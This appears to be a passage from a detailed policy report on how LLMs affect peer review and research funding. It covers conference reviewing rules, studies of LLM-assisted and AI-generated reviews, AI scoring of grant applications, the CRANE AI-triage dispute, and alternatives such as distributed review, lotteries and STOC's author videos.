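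The objection is still strong, because the co-authors could not have prevented the breach. They can check their own paper and its references before submission, but reviews are confidential, so they have no right to see what a colleague writes about someone else's work. Punishing co-authors can make teams choose their reviewer more carefully, but they still can't supervise the reviews that person writes.

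It would be fairer to penalise the reviewer personally, for example by barring them from submitting to the next conference, and to give the co-authors a week to find someone to redo the reviews. The paper would be rejected only if they failed to do so. This would take the chairs some time in a tight schedule, but it would also replace the deleted reviews, for which ICML's area chairs had to find new reviewers.

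### What LLM help does to the content of reviews

In *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used software to label each sentence in a review by topic, such as clarity, originality or soundness. LLM-assisted reviews at ICLR and NeurIPS were longer than others. At ICLR, a larger share of the text summarised the paper and a smaller share discussed its originality. The mix of topics changed little at NeurIPS, perhaps because its public reviews are mostly of accepted papers.

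Other changes in reviewing since ChatGPT's release could explain part of the difference in topics, because the researchers used reviews from before the release as their examples of reviews written without LLM help. But one would expect reviewers who rely on LLMs to shift from originality to summary, since LLMs describe a paper well but are worse at judging what specialists would find new.

A conference asks for three or four reviews because different readers notice different problems. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) measured how often reviewers of the same paper make the same criticisms. An LLM listed the separate criticisms in each review and matched them across reviews of the same paper. The overlap between two reviews is the number of criticisms they share divided by the number in the shorter list. If one review makes seven criticisms, another makes nine and they share one, the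 overlap is 1/7, or 14%.

At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027:

| | ICLR 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Criticisms per review | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Criticisms shared by two reviews | 0.61 | 1.10 |
| Different criticisms in three reviews | 19.9 | 19.0 |
| New criticisms added by the third review | 6.12 | 5.46 |

Across the two years, pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as LLM-written overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than pairs of unflagged reviews of the same paper. Similar wording might have made the flagged reviews easier to match, so Gusev had an LLM rewrite pairs of older human reviews without changing the arguments they made. This raised the overlap by less than one percentage point, so style explains only a small part of the gap.

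Overlap also rose between unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have taken their criticisms from an LLM but written the reviews themselves, which no detector would flag. An area chair who sees the same objection in two LLM-assisted reviews shouldn't treat it as two independent findings. More agreement isn't always bad, though, because two careful readers should both find a fatal flaw. The third review still adds most of what it used to, so the loss so far is modest.

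### What it does to scores

Emi found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores and concluded that reviewers were handing over their judgement as well as their writing. Sharma and colleagues asked whether LLM-assisted reviews also favour LLM-assisted papers. At first it looked as if they did. These are the average ratings at ICLR 2024 and 2025, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| | Other reviews | LLM-assisted reviews | Difference |
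|---|---|---|---|
| Other papers | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| LLM-assisted papers | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

The researchers' explanation is that LLM-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers in general, and that a larger share of LLM-assisted papers are weak. Suppose LLM-assisted reviews add half a point to the score of every weak paper and nothing to strong ones. If 80% of LLM-assisted papers and 40% of other papers are weak, the LLM-assisted papers gain 0.4 points on average and the others gain 0.2. This difference could be mistaken for favouritism, even though equally weak papers get the same increase whether or not they were LLM-assisted.

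To test this, they set aside one human review of each paper as a measure of its quality. Among papers that this review rated 3 or lower, LLM-assisted reviews scored 0.4 to 0.5 points above the other human reviews. The gap disappeared for better papers. LLM-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest. When they compared only reviews of the same paper, the extra leniency towards LLM-assisted papers fell from 0.38 points to 0.10, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

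The explanation is convincing for the weakest papers but less certain for those of medium quality. One of the analyses still found extra leniency towards medium-quality LLM-assisted papers, and there were only about 65 such papers at each of the two middle ratings. Leniency towards weak papers is a problem in any case, since a conference mainly needs reviewers to identify them. The people involved seem to correct some of this leniency, since GPT-4o, an older model, gave nearly every paper a 6 or 7 when the researchers had it write whole reviews by itself.

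Papers with the same reviewer scores also had about 24% higher odds of acceptance when the area chair's summary was LLM-assisted. For a paper with a 50% chance of acceptance, that would mean a 55% chance instead.

All these comparisons are weakened by the fact that reviewers chose whether to use an LLM. A reviewer short of time may be more likely both to use one and to give a safe, middling score. ICML's randomised trial avoids this problem. Among papers whose authors allowed Policy B, the chairs moved a random 10% to Policy A. The acceptance rates were 27.0% under A and 26.5% under B, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under B were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly better, partly because of their length.

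The chairs also randomly assigned some reviewers to policy A or B. On 940 papers with reviewers from both groups, the scores differed by 0.002 points, with a 95% interval from −0.067 to 0.071. This is good evidence about the effect of the policies, but weaker evidence about the effect of LLMs, because so many people broke the rules. Among reviews by the randomised reviewers, Pangram classed 48% as human-written under A and 35% under B. If the policy changed LLM use in only 13 of every 100 reviews, using an LLM could have raised the scores in those reviews by half a point without the trial detecting it. If it changed use as much as the survey answers suggest, from 22.5% of reviewers to 91.5%, the effect can't be much more than a tenth of a point.

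A conference choosing between the two policies therefore has little reason to worry about scores and can decide based on confidentiality, authors' wishes and what it can enforce.

### Writing a rule that reviewers can follow

Rules that allow only polishing are popular but hard to enforce with detectors. If reviewers had polished all of the more than 75,000 reviews at NeurIPS 2025, a detector that misclassified 3% of them would have wrongly flagged about 2,250. Polishing can also change a review's content. Saha and colleagues found that LLMs sometimes add new points if the reviewer also uploads the paper or doesn't tell them to keep the content unchanged.

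An organiser could set separate rules for which tools reviewers may put a submission into and what they must do without an LLM. A funder should keep proposals out of external tools, as the ERC does, because the ideas are unpublished and may be worth stealing. A conference where most papers are public can reasonably allow secure tools if the authors agree.

ICML's example for Policy B is a good model for how reviewers should form their judgement. The reviewer reads the paper, using an LLM if necessary to explain unfamiliar concepts. Then, without the LLM, they write a summary, the strengths and weaknesses, an overall verdict with the three main reasons for it, and questions for the authors. After that, they use the LLM only to polish the text. The organiser can't watch reviewers follow these steps, but the instruction removes much of the uncertainty that ICML's reviewers complained about.

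Penalties for reviewers, like those for authors, should depend on faults that a person can confirm. ICLR lets authors confidentially report invented references and false claims in a review to the area chair, and the reviewer can lose their own submissions as a result. The review form can make such faults easier to find by asking reviewers to give the page, equation or table behind each major criticism.

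The form can also include a short field for LLM use. Kim and colleagues suggest that reviewers could note, for example, that they used an LLM to help verify a particular theorem, so the area chair knows what to check. Here too, the organiser should promise not to penalise permitted uses.

Many reviewers in the ICML survey wanted fewer papers to review and better matches with their expertise. A reviewer with three papers in their own subject needs an LLM less than one with six papers outside it.

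## Using AI to screen, score and comment on submissions

A funder or journal can't easily see or control how reviewers use LLMs in private. If it runs the AI itself, it can choose the model, keep submissions confidential and test the results. The more the AI decides, the more testing it needs. An editor can quickly dismiss a mistaken note about a reference, but if an AI rejects a good proposal, the error may go unnoticed.

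### Checks of facts and references

Large publishers already run automated checks on most submissions, according to a survey of these tools by the founders of the planned Alignment journal, which will cover research on aligning AI with human intentions. In 2025, Springer Nature used one tool to check nearly half a million manuscripts for items such as data-availability statements, ethics declarations and trial registrations. Frontiers uses software to look for manipulated images, plagiarism and suspicious references, which helps it filter out about 35% of submissions before an editor sees them.

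That 35% measures how much work the checks save, not how often they are right. Publishers disclose little about how their systems work, so an organiser should test any tool before relying on it. Testing it on 200 references that staff have already checked by hand would take an afternoon.

Many tools can confirm that a cited paper exists, but according to the Alignment journal's founders, tools that check whether the paper supports the claim it is cited for are only starting to appear.

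### Feedback on reviewers' drafts

At ICLR 2025, an AI system commented on the reviews instead of the papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Two LLMs suggested comments, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate or trivial ones, and a fifth formatted them. The comments also had to pass automated tests. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the comments, and the reviewer was free to ignore them.

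One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. An AI system pointed to a table in the paper that seemed to answer the question, and the reviewer asked about a newer version of Llama instead. The system cost about 50 cents per review.

The researchers randomly selected 22,467 of the conference's 44,831 reviews. The system posted feedback on 18,946 of these, and most of the others didn't need any. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their review, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Even if no selected reviewer without feedback had made revisions, the rate for the whole selected group would still have been 13 percentage points above the control group's.

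In a blinded comparison, two AI researchers preferred the revised reviews 89% of the time. They evaluated only 100 examples, all from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. The result shows that reviews improve when reviewers follow most of the advice, but not how much the typical revision helped. Revised reviews were also about 80 words longer on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite evidence that people who evaluate reviews are biased by their length.

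There is little evidence that the feedback changed decisions. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for the others. Given the number of papers, the true difference could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to about 3 percentage points. Authors wrote 6% longer replies to the selected reviews, which may or may not mean that the discussion was better. Still, the feedback was cheap and left every judgement to the reviewer, so offering it carries little risk for a conference.

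### An extra review without a score

In 2026, the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review a clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) reports that the AI gave no score or recommendation and didn't replace any human reviewer. The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for related work, and it then criticised and revised its own draft. All the reviews were ready in less than a day and cost under $1 each, which OpenAI covered with donated computing credits.

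The conference then asked authors, reviewers and chairs to rate individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2, and received 5,834 responses. AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. These are the five largest advantages and the three disadvantages:

| Criterion | Result for AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | 0.67 better |
| Raising points the respondent hadn't considered | 0.61 better |
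| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | 0.54 better |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | 0.49 better |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 better |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | 0.22 worse |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 worse |

These ratings reflect what people thought of the reviews and are weak evidence that the reviews were correct. A respondent could credit a review with finding technical errors without checking whether they were really errors. Authors know their papers best, but they have a reason to prefer a review that can't lower their score. Respondents volunteered and knew which reviews came from the AI. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, so the averages partly compare different groups. The preference for AI reviews was weaker among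 reviewers and chairs than among authors.

Of the reviewers and chairs who responded, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it hadn't. Nearly half (46.6%) thought it had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% thought it had missed problems a person would probably have caught. The survey can't show whether those who changed their minds were right to.

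Biswas and colleagues also tested the system more directly by having an LLM plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference and counting how many the system found. It caught 64%, compared with 43% for an LLM given a single prompt. It did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors of significance (45%), such as a misleading account of what earlier research had achieved.

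The test has two weaknesses. LLM-made errors may be easier for another LLM to find than researchers' own mistakes. The test also counted only the errors that the system caught, not its false alarms, so a system that listed every conceivable fault would have scored 100%. A conference could estimate the share of valid criticisms in its AI reviews to within about 7 percentage points by asking specialists to check 200 of them, chosen at random.

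A journal can limit the extra reading that AI reviews create by using them only for papers it is likely to publish. *NEJM AI*, a medical journal, did this with clinical trial papers that several editors already expected to accept. According to the Alignment journal's founders, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found statistical problems that some human reviewers had missed, such as implausible justifications for the sample size.

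Reviewers who read the AI review before writing their own may simply repeat its criticisms, so an organiser should release it only after the human reviews have been submitted.

### Scoring papers

Editors can sort submissions by score without reading anything, so a score has more influence than a list of comments. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) tested whether such scores predict what journals publish in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* They had GPT-4o referee papers from 2024 finance meetings, then checked which ones appeared in the field's top three journals within two years. GPT-4o's training data ended before the meetings, so it could not have included the outcomes.

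Papers that scored one standard deviation higher were 2.9 percentage points more likely to be published, against an average publication rate of 6.5%. The model's scores for correctness and clarity predicted publication, but its scores for originality and significance did not. The same was true of the newer GPT-5's scores for correctness, originality and significance. Lu and colleagues conclude that LLMs can check the correctness of research but not its importance.

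That conclusion is slightly too strong. Only about 18 of the 276 papers (6.5%) were published, so the study could easily have missed a modest link with originality. But the AAAI results also support the conclusion, since the most common complaint in the survey's written comments was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly. The link with clarity may not last now that LLMs make it easy to polish prose.

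Scores also depend on the prompt. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, had the model DeepSeek-V3.2 score 7,083 ICLR papers with ten different prompts. With a standard prompt, its scores averaged 1.46 points above the human scores on a ten-point scale. When the researchers added guidance for area chairs, including an instruction to choose the lower rating when in doubt, the difference fell to 0.20 points. The model's ranking of the papers matched the human ranking about equally well with both prompts, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.39.

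A conference that rejected every paper below a fixed AI score could reject far more papers after a small change to the prompt. Rejecting a fixed share of the lowest-ranked papers avoids this problem, but two prompts that agree equally well with the reviewers overall can still put different papers at the bottom. An organiser should run several prompts, average the results and check how many papers fall below the cutoff under some prompts but not others.

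### Prestige bias

An LLM's assessment may also depend on who wrote the paper. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini ten published papers, varied only the author's name and university, and collected 402,500 responses. In the physical, biological and social sciences alike, the model gave lower quality scores when the author was listed at Bridgewater State University or California State University, Stanislaus, than at Harvard or Stanford.

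The effect on recommendations to reject was smaller and mostly disappeared after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. One exception was that low prestige hurt women more than men. The large number of responses makes the averages precise for these ten papers, but ten papers are a small sample of science, and GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model. Howell and colleagues also cite an audit of nine LLMs, which found that the models consistently favored highly ranked institutions when judging machine-learning papers.

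Organisers can reduce this bias by removing names and affiliations before the AI reads a submission. They can do this even for grants, where the human panel needs to know who the applicant is. But removing these details may not be enough for well-known work. Before the researchers altered the titles and abstracts, the model could identify who had really written six of the ten papers, because earlier versions or news reports had appeared in its training data. Organisers can test their own systems by swapping the affiliations on a few hundred old submissions and checking whether the scores change.

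### Scoring grant applications

Grant applications are harder to study because funders keep them confidential. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, covering 2,267 applications to four UK calls from 2023, two in the social sciences and two in engineering and the physical sciences. The researchers worked in a secure system with no internet access, so they could use only open models, which anyone can download and run. They tested six small or medium-sized models.

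Google's Gemma 3 27B performed best. The researchers had it score each application ten times with slightly different prompts and averaged the scores. They then measured the correlation between its ranking and those of the original reviewers and panel members, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relation.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Model and the average of the reviewers | 0.26 |
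| Model and a single reviewer | 0.19 |
| One reviewer and another | 0.24 |
| Model and the average of the panellists | 0.17 |
| Model and a single panellist | 0.14 |
| One panellist and another | 0.38 |

The model agreed with an individual reviewer somewhat less well than another reviewer did (0.19 against 0.24). The model's 0.26 is not comparable with the reviewers' 0.24 because it measures agreement with the average of several reviewers. Averaging removes some of their individual quirks, which makes the average easier to predict than any one reviewer.

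The gap is much wider for panellists, but the comparison is less fair. Unlike the model, panellists had read the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which probably made them agree more. Panellists also scored only the shortlisted applications, and proposals are harder to rank once the weakest have been removed.

The model also had less information than the reviewers. It received only the vision and approach sections, not, for example, the budget or a separate account of the team. Thelwall and colleagues therefore consider their correlations conservative.

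*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) had earlier tested similar models on 142 Swedish medical applications from 1994. Gemma 3 27B agreed better with the experts when given only the title and summary (0.33) than when given the full text (0.24). With so few applications, the difference could be due to chance. But a model that can score a project without the full plan may be scoring it on topics and methods that reviewers usually like. If so, it would tend to give low scores to the unusual projects that some funders most want to find.

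### What rejecting the bottom half would cost

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals and wants to reject some before full review. The next table estimates how many of the best 100 (those with the highest average reviewer scores) it would reject, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. The last column gives the estimate for one additional reviewer who agrees with the others as well as they agree with each other.

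| Share rejected | Lost by drawing lots | Lost by using Gemma 3 27B | Lost by using one human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 10% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Bottom 20% | 20 | 9 | 6 |
| Bottom 50% | 50 | 31 | 25 |

If the funder rejected the bottom half, it would lose nearly a third of its best proposals. A single human reader would do only slightly better, and a lottery would lose about half. The main mistake is to reject half the proposals on one weak opinion, whether it comes from an AI or a person. Rejecting only the bottom tenth would lose about three of the best 100, but would save only a tenth of the work.

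Stronger models may do better. Gemma 3 27B was already far behind the best commercial models in late 2026, and nobody has published a comparable test of those models on recent national grant applications. Reviewers disagree so much that even a model that predicted their consensus perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.49 with a single reviewer, but that still leaves plenty of room to improve on 0.19. A funder could test a newer model on its own past applications before using it in a live call, as UKRI plans to do.

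The Spanish foundation "la Caixa" uses LLMs more cautiously. As Sandström and Thelwall describe, its system sends the lowest-scoring proposals to two human experts for a quick review. The foundation rejects a proposal at this stage only if both experts agree that it is weak. All the others get three detailed reviews. This prevents the AI from rejecting a proposal by itself, but it has saved only a small number of reviews because experts still have to read every proposal that the AI marks down.

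### The CRANE call

In 2026, the Cyber Security Research and Networking Environment (CRANE), a British research network, let AI reject applications without this protection. The University of Oxford leads CRANE, which has £6 million from one of UKRI's research councils, according to Greenberg's *UKRI Launches Cybersecurity Network to Improve UK Resiliency*. In June, CRANE opened a call for pilot projects, offering up to £50,000 per project from a total of about £580,000.

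In its call document, the CRANE network (2026) warned that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment of proposals". It added that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. On 25 September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half of the applications before anyone read them. On 5 October, the magazine's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that the network had agreed to reassess all the applications after a backlash from academics.

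CRANE had disclosed that it might use AI, but applicants could reasonably have expected a person to read their proposals. Some applications never reached a reviewer or the panel, so neither the promise of accountable reviewers nor the panel's ranking applied to them. A clear notice would have told applicants that AI alone might reject an application, what criteria it would use and how to request a human reading.

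Thelwall and colleagues suggest that AI decisions might occasionally be acceptable for small grants, where expert time costs too much relative to the award. That supports using AI in a call like this one, but CRANE limited proposals to 4,000 words, which take about 20 minutes to read. If there had been 100 applications, someone could have read the rejected half in about 17 hours, which seems little time for a call worth more than half a million pounds.

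If CRANE doesn't tell the new reviewers which applications the AI rejected, the reassessment could also show how many of those they would fund. Any funder that uses AI triage could run the same check routinely by sending a random sample of low-scoring proposals to full review.

The sample has to be fairly large. Suppose the AI puts 500 proposals in the bottom half, the funder fully reviews 50 of them, and three turn out to be fundable. The best estimate is that the bottom half contains 30 fundable proposals, but the true number could plausibly be from about 6 to 80.

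The dispute also raised the question of who is responsible for a rejection. UK funders now leave most of the judgement to academic reviewers and panels. Thelwall and colleagues point out that if LLMs replaced reviewers, funders would take on this responsibility and have to look for bias and other unintended effects themselves. Salmon reports in *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (2026) that UKRI lists AI-assisted assessment among its reforms but has promised to keep human judgement central to funding decisions.

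### Applicants who write for the model

Tests on old applications probably make AI scoring look more reliable than it would be in regular use. The applicants in the UK study wrote their applications in 2023, when they had little reason to expect an AI to score them. Thelwall and colleagues warn that applicants may start to write for the AI instead of for human readers, and some respondents to the AAAI survey worried that authors might do the same.

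An applicant could try to raise a proposal's AI score without any technical skill. They could ask an LLM for ten versions, score them with a model similar to the funder's and submit the highest-scoring one. If the scores vary randomly around the same average, the best of ten will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above it, even though the project is the same.

Even a small gain could matter because LLMs tend to give different proposals similar scores. In the UK study, Gemma 3 27B's average scores had a standard deviation of about 0.3 on a six-point scale, compared with more than 0.8 for reviewers' average scores. An applicant who gained 0.15 points by rewording an average proposal would rank above roughly 69% of the others.

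A funder can make AI scores harder to manipulate by keeping its exact prompts private and changing them between calls. It should also remove any hidden instructions to the AI from proposals. But applicants can still learn what LLMs generally score highly, such as a confident tone. Before using scores in a live call, the funder could test them by having an LLM reword each of 50 old proposals several times without changing the research. If the rewording often moves a proposal across the cutoff for rejection, the scores are too easy to manipulate to be used for rejecting proposals.

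## Asking for evidence other than prose

Polished writing is no longer good evidence that a project is strong, so organisers are looking for other evidence. They can question applicants, ask for early results or look at past work. They can also change who reads the proposals. UKRI is trying several of these approaches.

### UKRI's eight measures

AI is only one reason for the measures UKRI began to introduce in October 2026. UKRI has also promised to at least halve its processing times by 2031.

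| Measure | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Demand management | Limits on applications to popular calls, usually for each institution |
| Larger, longer grants | Fewer competitions for money tied to government and social priorities |
| Freedom for programme directors | Staff choose the assessment method that suits each call |
| Interviews | Checks in person for higher-risk awards |
| Distributed peer review | Applicants to a call review one another's proposals |
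| Staff triage | UKRI staff sort applications first and may reject some without outside review |
| Weighted criteria | A trial that balances excellence against the call's strategic aims |
| AI-assisted assessment | A test of what an AI would have concluded about past applications |

Of these, only interviews are sure to produce new evidence about the applicant. Most of the others reduce the number of applications or change who reads the same text and how they weigh it. UKRI's *Improving the funding service* warns that no single measure will suit every call.

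Larger grants reduce the amount of reading but support fewer projects. A funder that replaces 20 grants of £250,000 with five of £1 million supports 15 fewer. Salmon quotes Hetan Shah, the British Academy's chief executive, as saying that "bigger isn't always better" in the humanities and social sciences. In *Understanding Changes to the UKRI Funding Strategy*, written for early-career dementia researchers, Couch (2026) asks who might be left behind.

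### Interviews

An applicant can have an LLM write every line of a proposal, but in an interview they have to answer questions they haven't seen. UKRI's announcement mentions promising trials of distributed peer review but gives no results for interviews.

Interviews take too long to give to every applicant. An ERC panel that interviews 44 finalists for 30 minutes each spends 22 hours on them, with about 14 members present. Interviewing all 275 of its applicants would take almost 140 hours. Organisers therefore have to hold interviews after the panel has rejected most applicants on paper. The panel can then find out if a finalist doesn't understand the project, but interviews don't help good applicants who were rejected at the first reading.

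Applicants can use LLMs to rehearse for interviews. This is mostly harmless, because anyone who can answer unexpected follow-up questions has learned the project. But in a video interview, an applicant could read an LLM's answers off the screen, which is a good reason to meet in person when a lot of money is at stake.

Interviews also favour confident, fluent speakers, so they could bring back the language disadvantage that LLM editing reduces. A panel can limit this by using interviews only to check that applicants understand their own projects. It could ask every applicant why they chose their sample size, which earlier study is most similar to theirs, and what they would do if the first experiment failed. The panel would change an applicant's ranking only if their answers showed that they didn't understand the project.

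### Distributed peer review

Distributed peer review began among astronomers competing for telescope time, according to Stafford's *Distributed Peer Review*. Under the British government's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, updated in June 2026, each applicant reviews up to five others' applications within three to four weeks.

Like reciprocal reviewing at conferences, the method adds reviewers as applications increase. The UK's arts and humanities council, AHRC (2026), has adopted it for large grants, and UKRI (2026) for a call on explainable AI. The government plans to extend it to every UKRI research council, according to the Research on Research Institute's *UK Government boosts investment in metascience*.

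UKRI first tried it on one call, for fellowships on the social science of AI. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* reports that the approach saved about three months, making the process 53–65% faster than usual. 84% of applicants surveyed agreed that reviewing had expanded their knowledge of the field.

The trial also measured how consistent the scores were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Consistency rose from 0.4 with three reviewers per proposal to 0.7 with nine. A standard formula predicts the consistency of an average of *n* reviewers from that of a single reviewer, *r*:

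n · r / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

If three reviewers reach 0.4, *r* is about 0.18, and nine should reach 0.67. Any funder would therefore get about the same improvement by averaging more opinions. Applicants don't have to be better judges than a panel, and the advantage of distributed review is that it can supply nine of them as reviewers.

The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, ran a more informative trial. It put the same 140 proposals through a panel and through distributed review, as Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for Distributed Peer Review in Research*, describe:

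| | Panel | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 140, after a shortlist of 70 | 1,387, covering all 140 proposals |
| Time taken | 13–14 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Review time per proposal | 45 minutes to 4 hours | 12.3 hours (median) |
| Proposals recommended | 11 | 10 |

Only three proposals won under both methods. Two random draws would have shared about 0.8 on average, so the methods did agree to some extent. They agreed mostly on which proposals were serious contenders, and hardly at all on which of those should win. Eight of the applicants' ten winners were among the 42 proposals that the panel discussed, compared with three expected by chance. The panel then chose only three of those eight, compared with about two if it had picked its 11 winners from the 42 at random.

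Distributed review was faster, but it used at least three times as many hours of reviewing. The 323 reviewers each spent roughly five hours writing about four reviews. Most didn't find this excessive, but the proposals were short. With full-length proposals, tired applicants would have a stronger reason to let an LLM write their reviews.

Applicants also have an incentive to mark down their rivals. Stafford and colleagues found no sign of this, and it would have been hard to do effectively. A dishonest reviewer could lower the scores of only four or five competitors out of 139, each proposal had about ten scores, and the foundation discarded outliers. Stafford argues a funder must still address the suspicion, because applicants who believe others are cheating will distrust the result even if they are wrong.

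The method works best when applicants can understand one another's proposals, as in a call for time on a single telescope or an interdisciplinary call that requires everyone to write for outsiders. Stafford doubts the method would suit a call open to every subject, because the only applicant who studies Egyptian hieroglyphics, for example, would have no expert reviewer. Funders should also warn applicants that competitors will read their unpublished ideas.

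### Staff triage

The Volkswagen trial also offers a little evidence on staff triage, because the foundation made an internal shortlist before the panel saw any proposals. The shortlist removed half of the proposals but only one of the ten that applicants later ranked highest, while a random cut would have removed about five. With a sample of only ten, the true rate at which staff remove top-ranked proposals could plausibly be above 40%.

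Staff can safely reject an application that is incomplete or outside the call's subject. Judging the science is riskier, since few staff will know the field, and an LLM can make a weak project look competent to a non-specialist. As with AI triage, the funder should send a random sample of the rejected applications to full review. Those reviews take up some of the time that triage saves. Wonkhe's *UKRI’s new strategy* makes the same point about UKRI's plans in general, that testing new methods requires time and expertise before it saves any time.

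### Lotteries among good proposals

Low agreement like that in the Volkswagen trial also occurs outside distributed review. Stafford cites a Dutch study in which two panels assessed the same proposals and agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. Huxiu's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026), a Chinese article based on a report in *Nature*, describes a 2018 study in which 43 reviewers scored 25 NIH applications and hardly agreed.

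If reviewers can't tell which proposals near the cut-off are better, a funder could draw lots among them. The Swiss National Science Foundation has allowed this since 2022. Its statisticians calculate a range of plausible ranks for each proposal. If a proposal's range crosses the funding line, the panel may enter it in a draw, or fund none of the proposals in that group. The reviewers still decide which proposals are clearly good enough and which are clearly too weak.

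The British Academy goes further and draws lots among all applications above a quality threshold. After it began doing this, applications rose by about 70%, and the share from applicants of Asian heritage grew from 13% to 19%. Universities that had not won before also received awards. These are good signs for outsiders, but other changes at the same time may have contributed. The Academy also has about 70% more applications to assess against the threshold.

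A Hamburg foundation that funds innovation in universities avoids this problem by drawing lots first and asking only the winners for a full proposal. According to Huxiu, this cut the estimated cost of review by about 68%, and women's share of the awards rose from 38% to about 47%. But the foundation never reads the ideas of most people who lose the draw, even good ones.

The UK Metascience Unit ran its own simulations and trials and concluded that there was too little evidence to call lotteries highly effective. A lottery among proposals near the funding line probably does little harm, but it saves little work because reviewers have already read the proposals. Critics add that taxpayers may object to funding by luck, and that a lottery can't replace experts' judgment of how a project fits with existing methods and questions.

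LLMs make entering a lottery cheaper too, so any funder that uses one should limit each person to a single entry.

Stafford suggests improving review instead, perhaps by asking reviewers only to identify projects that can't work. *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes of a scientist-designed peer-review* (Krummel, 2026) offers some support. In 162 reviews of biomedical papers, reviewers agreed more about the quality of the work than its likely impact. Removing the worst tenth of proposals wouldn't pick the winners when a funder can support only one in 20, but it would be a reasonable way to decide which proposals enter a lottery.

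### Outlines, early results and past work

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Main cost | How an LLM could help fake it | Who may lose out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short outline | The central idea | A few days per applicant | By writing all of it | People whose ideas need more explanation |
| Preliminary data | Whether a first step works | Months of research | By inventing plausible numbers | People without a laboratory or earlier grant |
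| Working code | Whether the method runs | Hours of checking | By writing code the applicant can't explain | People whose data must stay private |
| Track record | Whether the applicant finishes projects | Little, if reviewers read a few works | By inflating the number of papers | Newcomers and people who took career breaks |
| Lottery above a threshold | Nothing about the project | Little beyond setting the threshold | By helping weak proposals reach it | The strongest applicants |

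An outline is the easiest item in the table to fake, but it can still save a lot of work. Suppose 1,000 people would each spend four weeks on a full proposal. If they each spend three working days on an outline instead, and the funder invites 200 of them to write the full version, the total falls from 4,000 weeks to 1,400. If the easier format attracts twice as many applicants and the funder still invites 200, the total is 2,000 weeks. The funder should use the outline only to remove ideas that are unsuitable or already well studied, and ask for harder evidence from those it invites.

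Code and data are more useful as evidence if reviewers can change an input or an assumption. An LLM can produce a program that runs perfectly on the applicant's own example, so a reviewer learns more by running the program on a new input, or by asking the applicant in an interview what would happen if one assumption were false.

### STOC 2027

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted some of the strictest requirements. Its call for papers limits each author to five submissions and requires authors to put their names on them, reversing a 2023 move towards anonymity. The organisers publish every submission. Authors and reviewers may use LLMs but must disclose substantive use.

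STOC also requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes for each paper, in which at least one author appears and explains the problem, the main ideas and the difficult steps. Only reviewers and the programme committee can watch it. Under STOC's instructions, a paper without a video by 16 November 2026 counts as withdrawn.

In explaining the rules, the STOC committee writes that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. Some of the resulting papers will be correct, but STOC is also a meeting, and the committee is concerned that a talk is of little use if the speaker can't answer basic questions. An organiser that only wanted correct theorems would have less reason to ask for a video.

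A video of an author explaining a paper is harder to fake than the paper itself. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, considers such a video too expensive to generate for now and expects reviewers to recognise a script written by AI. The second claim seems optimistic, since an author could rehearse the script until it sounded natural. Reviewers also can't ask follow-up questions of a recording, so the committee could arrange a ten-minute call with the authors when it doubts a paper.

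Another concern in the blog is that the videos will hurt authors who aren't native English speakers. STOC's instructions make this worse by letting reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. It would be fairer to require a conversation with the author before any such rejection.

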